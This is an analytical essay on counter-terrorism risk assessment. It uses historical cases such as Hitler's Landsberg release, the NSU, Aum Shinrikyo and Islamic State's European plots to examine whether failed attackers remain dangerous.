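Leybold was an experienced prison official who had joined the service in 1896 and had run Landsberg prison since 1908, according to the town's administration, Stadt Landsberg am Lech. His description of Hitler's manners may well have been accurate. But a prisoner hoping for early release has every reason to be polite, whether he has abandoned his aims or is impatient to get back to them, so his politeness doesn't help anyone judge which is true.

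The prison had better evidence in its own files. AP's *Records show Hitler enjoyed special treatment in prison* reports that Peter Fleischmann, head of the Bavarian state archives in Nuremberg, counted 330 visitors in the records. Less than three weeks into Hitler's sentence, staff let in thirty to forty of them to celebrate his birthday. Ludendorff came several times and could talk to him unsupervised for as long as he liked, according to The Independent. The management had agreed to all of it. Hitler also wrote much of the first volume of *Mein Kampf* there. To check whether the process behind the putsch had stopped, an official could have read the visitors' cards, which showed that Hitler was still meeting his political contacts.

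There are signs that Leybold and his staff had stopped being neutral observers. Fleischmann found that the prison treated Hitler and his fellow Nazis far better than it treated socialists and communists, and gave them privileges such as plentiful beer. Hitler later claimed that everyone at Landsberg wept when he left and said, "We'd won them all to our cause" (Famous Trials, *Remarks of Adolf Hitler In and About Landsberg Prison*). He boasted habitually, so the claim deserves little trust by itself, but together with the visiting arrangements it is at least plausible.

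All of that was available in 1924. Nobody reading Leybold's report then could have known that the Nazis would come to power in 1933, through elections and after upheavals that no prison director could have foreseen. Even if Hitler had served all five years, he would have been free by the spring of 1929. It would also be wrong to treat him as typical of failed putschists. People still discuss his release, and not the release of the men imprisoned with him, because of what he went on to do.

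Hitler never repeated the putsch, but he still aimed to take power and turned to elections instead. An official who predicted in 1924 that he would not lead another armed rising in Munich would have been right, but the prediction would have been nearly worthless. An assessor who estimates the formula's r for another putsch gets a low number, but the r that matters is for another attempt to take power by whatever means look promising. The new route also had its own p, and the failure of 1923 was almost no evidence about it, because winning elections takes different skills from seizing a beer hall.

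### The Jena bomb-makers

The National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group, murdered ten people in Germany between 2000 and 2007. Nine were small businessmen or workers of Turkish, Kurdish or Greek origin, and the tenth was a policewoman. Investigators also attribute two bombings in Cologne and at least fifteen armed robberies to the group. They connected the crimes to the NSU only in November 2011, when two of its three core members died after a botched bank robbery (Fox News, 2015).

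A cross-party committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, spent nineteen months investigating how the authorities had missed the National Socialist Underground (NSU). *Empfehlungen des NSU-Untersuchungsausschusses des Deutschen Bundestags umsetzen!* (Schneider, Özdemir and colleagues, 2013) reprints the committee's joint findings with a motion in Hamburg's state parliament. The findings are useful here because the group's three core members, Uwe Böhnhardt, Uwe Mundlos and Beate Zschäpe, had come to police attention years earlier as bomb-makers who had hurt nobody.

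From 1996, prosecutors and the state criminal police in Thuringia investigated the three and several friends over bombs and dummy bombs found around the city of Jena. In November that year, police stopped Böhnhardt's car with all three inside and found an axe, a truncheon, a knife, a throwing star and several air, gas and blank-firing pistols. Prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove which passenger owned which weapon. They were also investigating whether the wider neo-Nazi network in which the three were active was a criminal organisation, and they dropped that inquiry too. Nobody could satisfactorily explain to the committee why it had never included the Jena bombs.

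In late 1997 Thuringia's domestic intelligence service followed Böhnhardt to a lock-up garage. Police searched it on 26 January 1998 and found 1.4 kilograms of TNT and several pipe bombs filled with explosive, at least one of which also contained pieces of metal. The committee counted three pipe bombs, while a note in the Bundestag's inquiry papers lists four. The TNT and metal are hard to reconcile with the view, which an assessor might have held until then, that people who plant dummies want attention and do not want to kill.

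The search was disorganised. The officer in charge was away on a course and the prosecutor was in hospital. Officers found the garage padlocked and had to wait for the fire brigade, while colleagues began searching the other addresses on time. Böhnhardt was at one of those addresses and saw from the warrant what the police were about to discover. He drove off and warned the others. Officers began securing the explosives at 10 a.m., but the team sent to arrest the three did not reach their homes until 2:50 p.m., and by then they had gone. The independent report *Gutachten der Schäfer-Kommission* (Thüringer Innenministerium, 2012) concluded that a judge could have issued arrest warrants that same day.

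Police found a list of addresses among Mundlos's papers in the garage and classed it as having no significance for the investigation. The committee noted that the officer who went through some of the papers had checked whether each item was illegal, but apparently never whether it might help find the three fugitives. They were only a few hours' drive away in the neighbouring state of Saxony, where old friends were helping them.

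By the end of January 1998, officials knew that these three people had moved from dummy explosives to real ones and had disappeared rather than face a court. This is strong evidence for both parts of r, because they were free and had given up their ordinary lives to stay free.

The authorities ended their search for the three in 2003. By then the trio had killed four people and set off the first Cologne bomb. Public information alone could have led an outsider to a different opinion of them. In November 2003 an anti-fascist magazine listed the Jena trio in a special issue on right-wing terrorist structures, according to the magazine's own anniversary text, carried by the left-wing website linksunten (2015). The magazine was right to class them as right-wing terrorists, but its editors did not know about the murders either, and a magazine that looks for right-wing terrorists will sometimes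 list people who are not.

Five quiet years were good evidence that the three had given up only if an assessor would probably have heard something had they stayed active. Suppose he starts with an even chance that a fugitive is still active. If an active attacker would by now have left a recognisable sign nine times out of ten, silence lowers that chance to 9%. If he would have left one only one time in ten, silence lowers it only to 47%. The NSU never claimed a murder while the killings went on, so its silence was almost worthless as evidence, but officials could know that only if they had first considered that a terrorist group might kill without claiming it. Police analysts working on the policewoman's murder took the lack of a claim as a reason to rule out a political attack. The committee called this inference mistaken and found it throughout the investigations.

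Much of the danger is clear only in hindsight. The committee found no indication that any authority knew before 4 November 2011 who had committed the crimes, or that any authority had supported or approved of them. In 1998 nobody could have foreseen a series of shootings across seven cities. Sebastian Edathy, the committee's chairman, said that Germany had played down how dangerous militant neo-Nazis were (quoted in Jakob (2013), *Chronik eines Desasters*), and the left-wing party Die Linke (2013) named this as a main cause in its separate opinion. That describes the attitude fairly, but the gravest early errors on the committee's own list were a bungled search, a misread address list and tips that agencies failed to share or use. Those mistakes let three people escape whom the police were trying to arrest, and officials could have made them without thinking the three harmless. The case is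 therefore weaker evidence that dismissing amateurs is dangerous than Edathy's remark suggests.

The committee also thought that the state had made the group more persistent. Slow investigations and dropped cases were common in Thuringia in the 1990s, and the committee judged that they had certainly helped convince the three and their supporters that even serious violence would go unpunished. It had no comparison to prove this. If it was right, r depends partly on how officials treat the early failures, and an assessor who estimates a low r and closes the case as trivial may be raising r by doing so.

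The old case could still have helped after the attacks began. When the first Cologne bomb badly injured a shopkeeper's daughter in January 2001, police asked the federal criminal police to search their national file of bomb and arson cases. The search was for the kind of container the bomb-maker had used, and it found nothing, although the three were in the file. According to the findings that Schneider and colleagues reprinted, a search for male right-wing extremists would have produced their names, among many others, and Thuringia's police had already received tips that the three had been in Cologne in 1998.

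In June 2004 a nail bomb in a largely Turkish shopping street in the same city wounded 22 people. Police again searched for earlier bombs of similar construction, but this time they went back only five years, which excluded the Jena garage, by then more than six years in the past. The investigators were looking for a repeated method, like the people who thought Hitler was finished because his putsch had failed. Böhnhardt, Mundlos and Zschäpe had kept their aim but switched to different bombs and a pistol.

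## Judging whether the attacker is skilled enough, or can get help

The National Socialist Underground's members shot ten people dead, so they did not need to become better bomb-makers to kill. How much skill an attacker needs depends on the harm he is trying to do, and someone who is bad at one kind of attack may be good enough at another. An assessor who thinks a failed attacker will try again therefore has to work out how much skill the harm takes, whether the attacker could switch methods, and whether anyone could supply what he lacks.

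### How much skill a deadly attack takes

Terrorists who killed dozens or even hundreds of people made many of the same blunders as terrorists who killed nobody. Kenney (2008) concluded this in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, a study of how Islamist militants in Britain and Spain learn to carry out attacks. Michael Kenney, then a professor at Pennsylvania State University, interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including police and intelligence officers, journalists, scholars and Muslim activists. The people he interviewed in Britain also included a dozen current or former Islamists and militants, but no militants in Spain would talk to him. For details of the bombings, he relied mostly on court papers, official reports and journalism.

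Kenney chose people for what they knew, often through introductions, and he warned that nobody could reliably generalise from such a sample. He also deliberately studied successful attacks, since a researcher who reads only about failed plots is likely to conclude that terrorists are incompetent.

One of the successful attacks was the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, which killed 191 people. Jamal Ahmidan, a drug trafficker who helped organise it, paid for the explosives with hashish. When he and two others went to a mine at night to steal them, they got lost and had to ring their supplier for directions. A Civil Guard officer stopped Ahmidan for speeding on his way back to Madrid. Ahmidan was driving a stolen car with false number plates and carrying a fake Belgian passport, and he took offence when the officer remarked on his birthplace. The officer cited him for not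 having the right papers, and the plot went ahead.

The bombers drove to the station together and left detonators and traces of explosive in a van parked about a hundred metres away. One bomb failed to explode, and the phone card inside it led police within two days to Jamal Zougam, who had supplied the phones. Others in the group went on using cards from the same batch, even to ring their families. Police traced the calls to a flat in Leganés, outside Madrid, where the remaining bombers made a last stand three weeks after the attack.

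The four men who bombed London on 7 July 2005 were careless too. One of them, Shehzad Tanweer, argued with a petrol station cashier about his change that morning and looked straight into a security camera. The four travelled into London together, talked loudly on the train and hugged at King's Cross before separating. All four were carrying identity documents when they died.

Some of these blunders matter less than others. A bomber who expects to die within the hour loses little by carrying his identity card, and Kenney accepted that the London bombers may have wanted to be identified. Arguing with a cashier is common, but it easily looks suspicious in security footage once you know what happened next. Ahmidan's speeding was far more serious because it could have ended the plot. The phone cards did not save anyone on the trains, but they allowed the police to stop a group that had planned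 further attacks.

It helps to judge an attacker's ability to stay undetected separately from his ability to build a weapon that works.

| Attack | Staying undetected | The weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, March 2004 | Careless, but good enough | Most of the bombs exploded | 191 deaths |
| London, 7 July 2005 | Careless, but good enough | All four bombs exploded | 52 deaths, besides the bombers |
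| London, 21 July 2005 | Good enough | None of the main charges exploded | No deaths from the bombs |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | Good enough to reach the targets | The car bombs failed | No deaths among the public |

In these four cases, the number of deaths depended on the weapon. The men behind the 2007 car bombs included medical doctors. In a shorter article with the same title, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney noted that they lacked the bomb-making skills of the petty criminals who had attacked London two years earlier. Education is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can build a bomb.

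Kenney used two ancient Greek words to distinguish technical knowledge (*techne*), which people can write down and teach step by step, from practical local knowledge (*mētis*), which they acquire by doing something in a particular place. A training camp in Pakistan can teach *techne*, but it cannot teach someone how to rent a flat in California without attracting attention.

Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia before al-Qaeda sent them to the United States to become pilots. They had almost no local knowledge. Mihdhar spoke no English and Hazmi barely any. They needed help to find somewhere to live, and soon lost interest in studying English, which they needed for flight training. Some American officials later called them "dumb and dumber". An assessor who had watched only these two could reasonably,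 and correctly, have concluded that they would never pilot an airliner in an attack. But al-Qaeda recruited other pilots who spoke English and had lived in Germany, and gave Hazmi and Mihdhar easier jobs on the same operation.

An amateur who grew up in the country he wants to attack has the opposite problem. He already has local knowledge, which is slow to acquire, but lacks technical skill, which someone else may be able to teach him. Faisal Shahzad was in roughly this position after his five days of bomb training. But Kenney did not think technical instruction alone was enough. People become competent with weapons by practising, which exposes them to the police. Some militants in Britain and Spain were so worried about attracting attention that they let trainees fire weapons only on the last day of a course. An assessor should therefore ask whether a failed attacker has anywhere to practise.

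Kenney gave several reasons why even trained militants are so careless. Fighting in Afghanistan or Bosnia does not prepare anyone to live undercover in a Western city. Suicide attacks kill the people who have just gained experience, and police pressure forces plotters to hurry. Some also believe that God has already decided the outcome. A former leader of Al-Muhajiroun, a British militant group, told him, "We don't need to take that many precautions." If bombers think the same way, their carelessness could be a sign of commitment. But the militants Kenney interviewed in Britain rejected attacks on civilians there, so their views are weak evidence of how the men who carried out such attacks thought.

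Poor tradecraft gives alert officers a chance to discover a plot, but Kenney wrote that it was "no excuse for underestimating the threat". His example was Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoes in December 2001. Reid had paid for his ticket in cash, and he arrived at the airport in Paris looking dishevelled and without luggage. Officials questioned him for so long that he missed his flight. He came back the next day, boarded and tried to light the fuse, but a flight attendant smelled his matches, and she and others on board overpowered him. Kenney thought Reid had come very close to killing about two hundred people and might have succeeded if he had gone about it slightly differently.

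Kenney's research cannot show how often careless attackers succeed, because he did not compare a complete set of careless plots with a set of careful ones. Carelessness probably makes attackers less dangerous overall, mainly because it gets many of them caught. In the earlier formula, the Madrid bombers' blunders reduced r, the chance of another attempt, but did little to reduce p, the chance that an attempt would succeed.

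### Changing to a method that works

Hitler turned to elections after his putsch failed. Other attackers keep using violence but change weapons. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult led by Shoko Asahara. From about 1990 it attempted at least nine biological attacks, and all of them failed, according to a 1998 New York Times investigation cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult then turned to chemical weapons.

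On 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential area of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, they released it on five underground trains in Tokyo during the morning rush hour. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, published by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. Other counts differ slightly.

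The most detailed research on the cult's weapons comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) set out to explain how the group had developed the weapons, because much less was known about its earlier efforts than about the subway attack. The researchers interviewed important members of the cult, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). A second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added evidence from insiders about the difficulties the cult had met.

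The researchers concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said at the launch of the first edition that biological work depended on a feel for the laboratory that people get only from experience. This is close to Kenney's distinction. The cult had money and educated scientists, but it lacked practical knowledge in biology and had more of what it needed in chemistry.

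An assessor who had known about all nine of Aum's biological failures, and had started from the uniform prior used earlier, would have put the chance of a tenth such attempt succeeding at 1 in 11, or about 9%. That is a sensible forecast for another biological attack, but it has almost no bearing on a chemical one, which takes different skills. To forecast what Aum would do next, the assessor would have had to list the methods within its reach and judge each separately.

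Aum Shinrikyo's failures were still evidence of how hard biological weapons are to make. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) argued that if such a rich and motivated group could not make a weapon capable of mass casualties, the task was probably much harder than many people claimed. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, emphasised that repeated failure had not dissuaded the cult. Both can be right, because the difficulty of making the weapon is a separate question from the group's persistence. An official who accepted Rosenau's argument and relaxed about Aum would have made the mistake of judging how dangerous the group was by its failure with one kind of weapon.

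The police do not appear to have recognised any of the nine failed attacks as attacks at the time, so they could not have dismissed them as clumsy. There is also no sign that they understood what had happened on 9 May 1994, when cult members put sarin on the car of a lawyer who was helping the cult's victims. The lawyer survived. A chronology from Japan's Ministry of Justice, compiled after the cult's crimes had come to light, records the attack.

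The attack the police did know about, at Matsumoto, was deadly. The local force made a different mistake there by blaming the wrong person. According to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article about the memoir of the police chief Takashi Kakimi, officers fixated on a local resident as the main suspect, which delayed them in considering other explanations.

Evidence against the cult then accumulated for months. Lawyers for its victims say they told police as early as April 1994 about sermons in which Asahara mentioned sarin. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, the prefectural police had traced purchases of raw materials for sarin to one of the cult's front companies within a month of the Matsumoto attack. On 1 January 1995, the national newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that investigators had found sarin residue in soil beside an Aum building.

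Police were planning to search the cult's premises from 22 March. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned on 18 March that a raid was likely and ordered his followers to prepare the subway attack, probably to prevent the raid. They carried out the attack two days later. Kakimi, who had headed criminal investigations at the National Police Agency, later regretted the police's "indecision". He said they could have searched the premises before completing their inquiries, because they already suspected that they contained sarin (Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*).

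Naofumi Miyasaki of Japan's National Defense Academy told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that the government had overlooked the cult's weapons capabilities for more than five years. That description is fair, since the police missed the early attacks, suspected the wrong man after a successful one, and hesitated once they had good evidence. None of these errors came from dismissing the cult because an attempt had failed. The case is strong evidence that attackers can change methods after repeated failure, but it is no evidence that officials tend to dismiss attackers who fail.

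Aum was also far from an ordinary group of amateurs. It reportedly had assets of more than $1 billion and nearly completed its own sarin plant. Few failed attackers can move to a more destructive weapon as Aum did. Most would have to choose something simpler, such as a knife, a car or a gun, which can make the next attack more likely to succeed but less deadly. To use invented figures, a bomb with a 5% chance of killing fifty people would cause an average of 2.5 deaths per attempt, while a knife attack with a 60% chance of killing one person would cause an average of 0.6. An assessor should therefore estimate both the chance of success and the likely harm for every method the attacker could manage.

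### Finding out whether the attacker is alone

In 2014 and 2015, Islamic State, the jihadist group that then ruled parts of Syria and Iraq, sent trained recruits back to Europe to carry out attacks. The New York Times counted at least 21 of them in records from France's domestic intelligence agency, and most failed. Local authorities repeatedly dismissed the plots as isolated or random acts, according to the newspaper's report, which The Irish Times published as *Isis sent operatives to Europe long before Brussels attacks*. On 13 November 2015, the same network killed 130 people in Paris.

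This looks like a very clear case of officials dismissing amateurs and suffering the consequences. To check, we need to look at how officials treated each of the earlier plots.

| Plot | Plan | How it ended | Sign of a wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim Boudina, February 2014 | A bombing in the south of France | French police arrested him near Cannes and found explosives | A caller from Syria told his mother that he had gone "on a mission" |
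| Mehdi Nemmouche, May 2014 | A shooting at the Jewish Museum in Brussels | He killed four people | He had telephoned Abdelhamid Abaaoud, an Islamic State organiser, in January |
| Verviers, January 2015 | An attack on Belgian police | Commandos killed two militants and captured a third | Abaaoud was directing the group by phone from Greece |
| Sid Ahmed Ghlam, April 2015 | A shooting at a church near Paris | He shot himself in the leg, and police arrested him | Handlers in Syria had arranged his weapons |
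| Reda Hame, August 2015 | A shooting at a concert or another crowded place | French police arrested him before he could strike | Abaaoud had recruited and trained him |
| Thalys train, August 2015 | A shooting on a train to Paris | Passengers overpowered the gunman, Ayoub el-Khazzani | He had travelled through Europe with Abaaoud |

Greek police stopped Boudina's taxi near the Turkish border on 3 January 2014 and found €1,500 and a bomb-making manual in French. They let him go because there was no warrant for his arrest. The French authorities already had him on a watch list and were tapping the phones of his friends and relatives, and they arrested him within six weeks. His Facebook messages placed him at a battle Islamic State fought in late 2013, but this appeared only on page 278 of a sealed court filing nearly two years later. According to The Irish Times, investigators failed to connect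 his links to the group with later cases.

The Nemmouche case is the best evidence for the claim that officials called the plots isolated. When police arrested him, he had a video claiming responsibility, with an Islamic State flag in it, yet a Belgian deputy prosecutor told reporters that he had "probably acted alone". But Nemmouche had murdered four people, so nobody could have reached that view because they thought he was incompetent. The prosecutor may have been partly right, since Nemmouche later complained to another prisoner that everyone had let him down after he returned from Syria. He could have carried out the shooting without much help and still have belonged to a group that was preparing other attacks.

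Investigators soon found Nemmouche's connection to Abaaoud, a Belgian from the Molenbeek district of Brussels. German officials had noticed a French alert on Nemmouche when he landed at Frankfurt in March, but they told the French only after he had left the airport. ProPublica, which investigated the European attacks with the television programme Frontline, reported that the officials had little time and no access to his full travel history.

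The authorities did not dismiss the Verviers plotters as harmless amateurs. Belgian services listened to calls from Greece, got help from American and French intelligence, and sent commandos to the safe house. Two days later Greek police raided two flats in Athens and found Abaaoud's fingerprints, according to CNN's *Tracking ISIS ambitions in Europe*, but he had already escaped. A phone he had used in Greece contained sketches, marked with the name of Brussels airport, of a man pushing a bomb on a luggage trolley. In March 2016, members of the network wheeled bombs into that airport.

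Ghlam, an engineering student, shot himself in the leg on his way to attack a church. That mistake made him easy to dismiss as an amateur, but he had also shot and killed a woman that morning. Investigators found encrypted messages in which his handlers told him where to collect his weapons and answered questions as minor as whether to wear a mask. By that August, the French press was reporting on the search for the people behind him. One of the handlers used the same alias as a man involved in the Verviers plot, so the two plots may have been linked.

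Hame was a computer technician who had spent barely a week with Islamic State, and his training consisted of a few days with a rifle, a grenade and encryption software. Marc Trévidic, then France's leading counter-terrorism magistrate, questioned him on 15 August and believed him, though the French authorities could easily have decided that he was a fantasist. Hame said that Abaaoud had wanted him to shoot people at a place such as a rock concert, and he described the group's preparations as a "factory" for attacks on Europe. Police had found Hame because another failed attacker recruited by Abaaoud gave them his name after being arrested in Poland, and officials correctly connected the two.

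El-Khazzani's failed shooting on the Thalys train came six days after that interview. He and Abaaoud had stayed in the same Budapest hotel earlier in the month, but investigators established this only later. Until then, they had little firm basis for treating him as part of Abaaoud's operation.

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that officials dismissed the attacker because he was clumsy. The claim that they discounted "each successive plot" is also too strong, because it does not fit Verviers or Hame. Officials did miss connections between cases, and in Nemmouche's case a prosecutor said publicly that there probably were none. That is a mistake about whether an attacker has help, and officials can make it as easily about a competent killer as about a clumsy attacker.

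Some officials also misjudged the scale of the coming attacks. Before Western air strikes on Islamic State began in August 2014, one told CNN that the threat of attacks had never been greater, but he and others expected many small attacks by individuals. Policymakers in the United States and Europe had seen the group as mostly interested in taking and governing territory, much as American officials had seen the Pakistani Taliban before the Times Square attempt. The small plots of 2014 were consistent with that view, so officials may have drawn the wrong lesson from them even while taking them seriously.

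### Why clumsiness is poor evidence of working alone

Islamic State's recruits were unskilled partly by the group's own choice. After the experienced fighters it sent to Verviers failed, it began giving new arrivals a few days of training and sending them home before anyone noticed they were gone. Their handlers could supply weapons, money and instructions from a distance. According to the New York Times, the group also meant the recruits' small attacks to test and stretch Europe's security services while it prepared larger ones.

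Investigators will nearly always learn more about hidden help from phone records, travel and money than from how crude the attempt was. To illustrate with made-up percentages, suppose that a third of failed attackers have help, and that the attempt looks crude in 60% of cases with help and 80% of cases without it. A crude attempt then lowers the chance that this attacker has help from 33% to only 27%. Suppose instead that investigators find a call to a known organiser, and that such calls turn up for 60% of attackers with help but only 5% of those without it. The chance then rises from 33% to 86%.

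One recruit's failure is also less reassuring if an organisation is sending others. If each recruit has a 10% chance of carrying out a deadly attack, an official who expects any one of them to fail will be right nine times out of ten. But if the organisation sends 21 recruits and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89%. In reality, the chances were not independent, since the recruits shared handlers and the police learned from each arrest. There may also have been many more than 21 recruits. Intelligence officials told ProPublica they estimated that Islamic State had sent as many as 200 operatives in the eighteen months before the Paris attacks.

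An attacker described as acting alone may be following an organisation's propaganda without ever having spoken to it, taking advice online from a handler he has never met, or returning from training abroad with orders. The forecast differs between these cases because a teacher can make his next attempt more likely to succeed, and an organisation that can replace him, as the IRA could, will remain a threat after his arrest. Abaaoud had superiors whose approval he needed, and another Belgian in Syria, Osama Atar, coordinated the attacks on Paris and Brussels. Abaaoud died days after the Paris attacks, but four months later the rest of the network killed 32 people in Brussels.

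### The weeks before Paris

The men who prepared the Paris attacks made plenty of mistakes. In August 2015, Mohamed Abrini, Salah Abdeslam and Ahmed Dahmani, who were helping Abaaoud from Belgium, drove a stolen car to the Netherlands, probably to buy weapons. The car's tracking system went off when they returned to Belgium, and police arrested Dahmani. Counter-terrorism officers found an Islamic State flag and propaganda in his home. They opened a file on him as a possible extremist but released him because they did not have enough evidence to prosecute him.

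On 9 September, Austrian police stopped Abdeslam as he drove two leaders of the attack team from Budapest towards Belgium. Abdeslam was on a European watch list and his passengers had forged Belgian identity cards. The Austrians let the car through, and the Belgians heard about the stop only months later. In October, Greek officials admitted two of the future suicide bombers as refugees. At least one carried a Syrian passport that Interpol had listed as stolen in 2014, but the Greeks were not regularly checking Interpol's database.

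At least 12 of the suspected Paris and Brussels attackers and their accomplices had come into contact with the police during stops, inquiries or arrests, and each time they were able to carry on. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French counter-terrorism judge, said the attacks "should never have happened". He may have been right, but the failures ProPublica documented were mostly weak border checks, incomplete databases, slow communication between countries and too few staff. An assessor who correctly judged every one of these men dangerous would still have needed information held by another country.

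The shortage of staff was especially serious in Belgium. Police in Brussels had questioned Abrini on 27 July after a tip that he had been to Syria. He denied it and showed them holiday photographs, and police did little with his file until October, when an overworked counter-terrorism squad took it up again. The squad could not follow him around the clock, so it hid a camera outside his home. On 11 November, two days before the shootings, the camera filmed him getting into a car to join the attack team. A Belgian official said that another week or two of investigation might have prevented the shootings, but stressed how many people the police were watching.

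## Choosing which failed attackers to keep watching

Every security service, like the Belgian police who were investigating Mohamed Abrini, has more suspects than it can follow, so it has to decide which ones get its investigators' time and write some off. Some researchers go further and argue that governments exaggerate the danger from amateurs much more often than they dismiss it.

### The evidence that most amateurs stay harmless

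*The Terrorism Delusion* (Mueller and Stewart, 2012) reviewed fifty cases since the attacks of 11 September 2001 in which Islamist extremists had targeted the United States, or seemed to. The people who wrote up the cases repeatedly described the plotters as incompetent, amateurish, muddled or foolish. In nearly half the cases, an informant or undercover agent had created the plot or done much to advance it. In those eleven years, nobody set off even a primitive bomb on American soil, and Islamist attackers killed about sixteen people there, all with guns. Outside war zones, Islamist terrorism killed 200 to 400 people a year worldwide, about as many as drown in bathtubs in the United States.

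The Taliban's suicide bombers in Afghanistan were often just as inept, according to Byman (2010), in *Most Terrorists Lack Training, Expertise*, an article he wrote with Christine Fair and first published as "The Case for Calling Them Nitwits". About half killed only themselves, and that rate had not improved over five years and hundreds of attempts. Some died before setting out, when a farewell hug set off their explosive vests. Byman and Fair wanted governments to publicise such failures, because a reputation for skill and piety helps militants recruit. They also thought that the United States had spent billions protecting ports that terrorists had shown little interest in attacking, and that a little more training for police and airport staff would have done more good.

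*Muslim "Homegrown" Terrorism in the United States*, by another political scientist, Brooks, gives the fullest explanation of why incompetence tends to last. Plotters need practice, materials and often accomplices, and they risk exposure whenever they look for them. Training abroad is hard to get and does not always help. Militants in Pakistan turned away five Americans because nobody local could vouch for them. Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, received al-Qaeda training but still had to ask his contacts in Pakistan for technical help, and the authorities intercepted the messages. Brooks counted eighteen plots by American Muslims against targets in the United States between September 2001 and the end of 2010. Only two of them killed anyone, and informants or undercover agents were involved in twelve from an early stage.

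Overstating the threat also does harm. According to Brooks, the FBI cut the number of agents in its criminal programme from 6,179 in 2001 to 4,353 in 2008 as it moved resources to terrorism. It brought 48% fewer cases over fraud against financial institutions, and then struggled to find investigators during the financial crisis. Heavy-handed policing can also alienate the people most likely to notice an attacker. Brooks cites a study of American jihadist cases which found that police learned of 22% of the suspects through tips from relatives or community members.

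Officials can have their own reasons to keep the threat looking large. In 2003 Michael Sheehan, a senior counter-terrorism official in the New York police, concluded that al-Qaeda "was simply not very good". Mueller and Stewart cite a journalist's account that Sheehan's bosses feared losing support for their work if his conclusion got out, and that everyone agreed he should keep it to himself for a while.

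Brian Jenkins, a veteran terrorism researcher, agreed with Brooks in Cato Unbound's *Getting the Threat Right* (2012) that homegrown jihadist terrorism had proved less of a threat than many feared, and judging by the numbers, they were right.

### Why the numbers do not settle a particular case

By the classification Mueller and Stewart use, only seven of the fifty plots got as far as an attempt. Three of the seven attackers tried to set off bombs, and all three bombs failed. The other four used guns or a car. Three of them killed people and the fourth injured nine. Only the bombs failed, so these attempts offer little reassurance about a failed bomber who can buy a rifle. Brooks herself thinks that Faisal Shahzad could have killed many people in Times Square, with a better chance of success, if he had used his rifle.

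Her explanation of why incompetence lasts also depends on somebody keeping watch. She cites the New York police commissioner's view that Shahzad bought weaker materials than he might have because he wanted to avoid attention. If that is right, some of what looked like ineptitude came from hiding from the police. An official who decides after such a failure that the man doesn't need watching would remove one of the reasons he failed.

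The Taliban figure is not very reassuring. If half the bombers killed only themselves, as many as half may have killed somebody else, and a 50% chance of success per attempt is very high in the repeated-attempt formula. The lack of improvement is also unsurprising, since a suicide bomber who blows himself up by mistake cannot learn from it. An assessor can learn something from that lack of improvement about the organisation that trained the bombers, but nothing about what an attacker who survives a failed attempt would do next.

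A sample of people whom the police caught may also contain too many inept plotters, because careful ones are harder to catch. Mueller and Stewart give a good reason to doubt that many skilled attackers went undetected. Any sensible plotter would want to act before the police found him, so if many capable ones had escaped notice, more than a few would probably have attacked. A handful could still have gone undetected, and Mueller and Stewart accept that a few of the inept men in their cases could eventually have done serious, if small-scale, damage.

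In April 2013 two brothers killed three people with bombs at the Boston Marathon. Mueller wrote afterwards that they did not seem any more competent than most of their predecessors, apart from their ability to make and detonate bombs. Those abilities were a large exception. In *Homegrown Terrorism Is Not On The Rise*, Brooks maintained her view that the threat was small, and one attack in a dozen years does not refute a claim about trends. But the FBI had investigated the elder brother in 2011, after a warning from Russia, and had closed the case.

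Cases involving undercover agents need separate treatment because they are poor evidence of an attacker's skill. In 2010 Mohamed Osman Mohamud tried to bomb a Christmas tree ceremony in Portland, Oregon, with a fake device that FBI agents had given him. The agents had also helped with his rent and supplied the van, so nobody can tell what he could have managed without them. Brooks reports that they repeatedly offered him a way out and that he never seemed to waver. That persistence is stronger evidence that he intended an attack than his reliance on the agents is that he was harmless. However, Brooks also suspects that the company of supposed fellow militants can strengthen a plotter's resolve.

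### Ten attackers among 23,000 suspects

The FBI already knew about two killers in Brooks's count of plots. Agents had interviewed Abdulhakim Mujahid Muhammad twice before he shot two soldiers in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 2009, killing one. They had also read between ten and twenty emails between Major Nidal Hasan and the extremist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, but the army did not hear of the emails before Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood. It is hard to say how many other people the FBI would have had to watch on the same grounds if it had kept watching both men.

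MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had about 3,000 active "subjects of interest" in 2017 and about 20,000 closed ones, whom it had stopped investigating. Suppose ten of these 23,000 people will attack. Suppose MI5 also has a screening test, much better than any real one, that catches 90% of future attackers and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. The test will flag nine of the ten attackers and about 1,150 of the other 22,990 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged will attack. If following one person day and night takes twenty officers, MI5 will need more than 23,000 officers to follow them all.

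A second test could shorten the list. If it kept 80% of the attackers and only 10% of the others, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about seven attackers and 115 others would remain. That list would be far more manageable, but MI5 would have missed about three of the ten attackers. In practice, the FBI also narrows its list in stages. Between December 2008 and March 2009 it opened 11,667 preliminary assessments of people and groups, which led to 427 fuller investigations, or about one for every 27 assessments.

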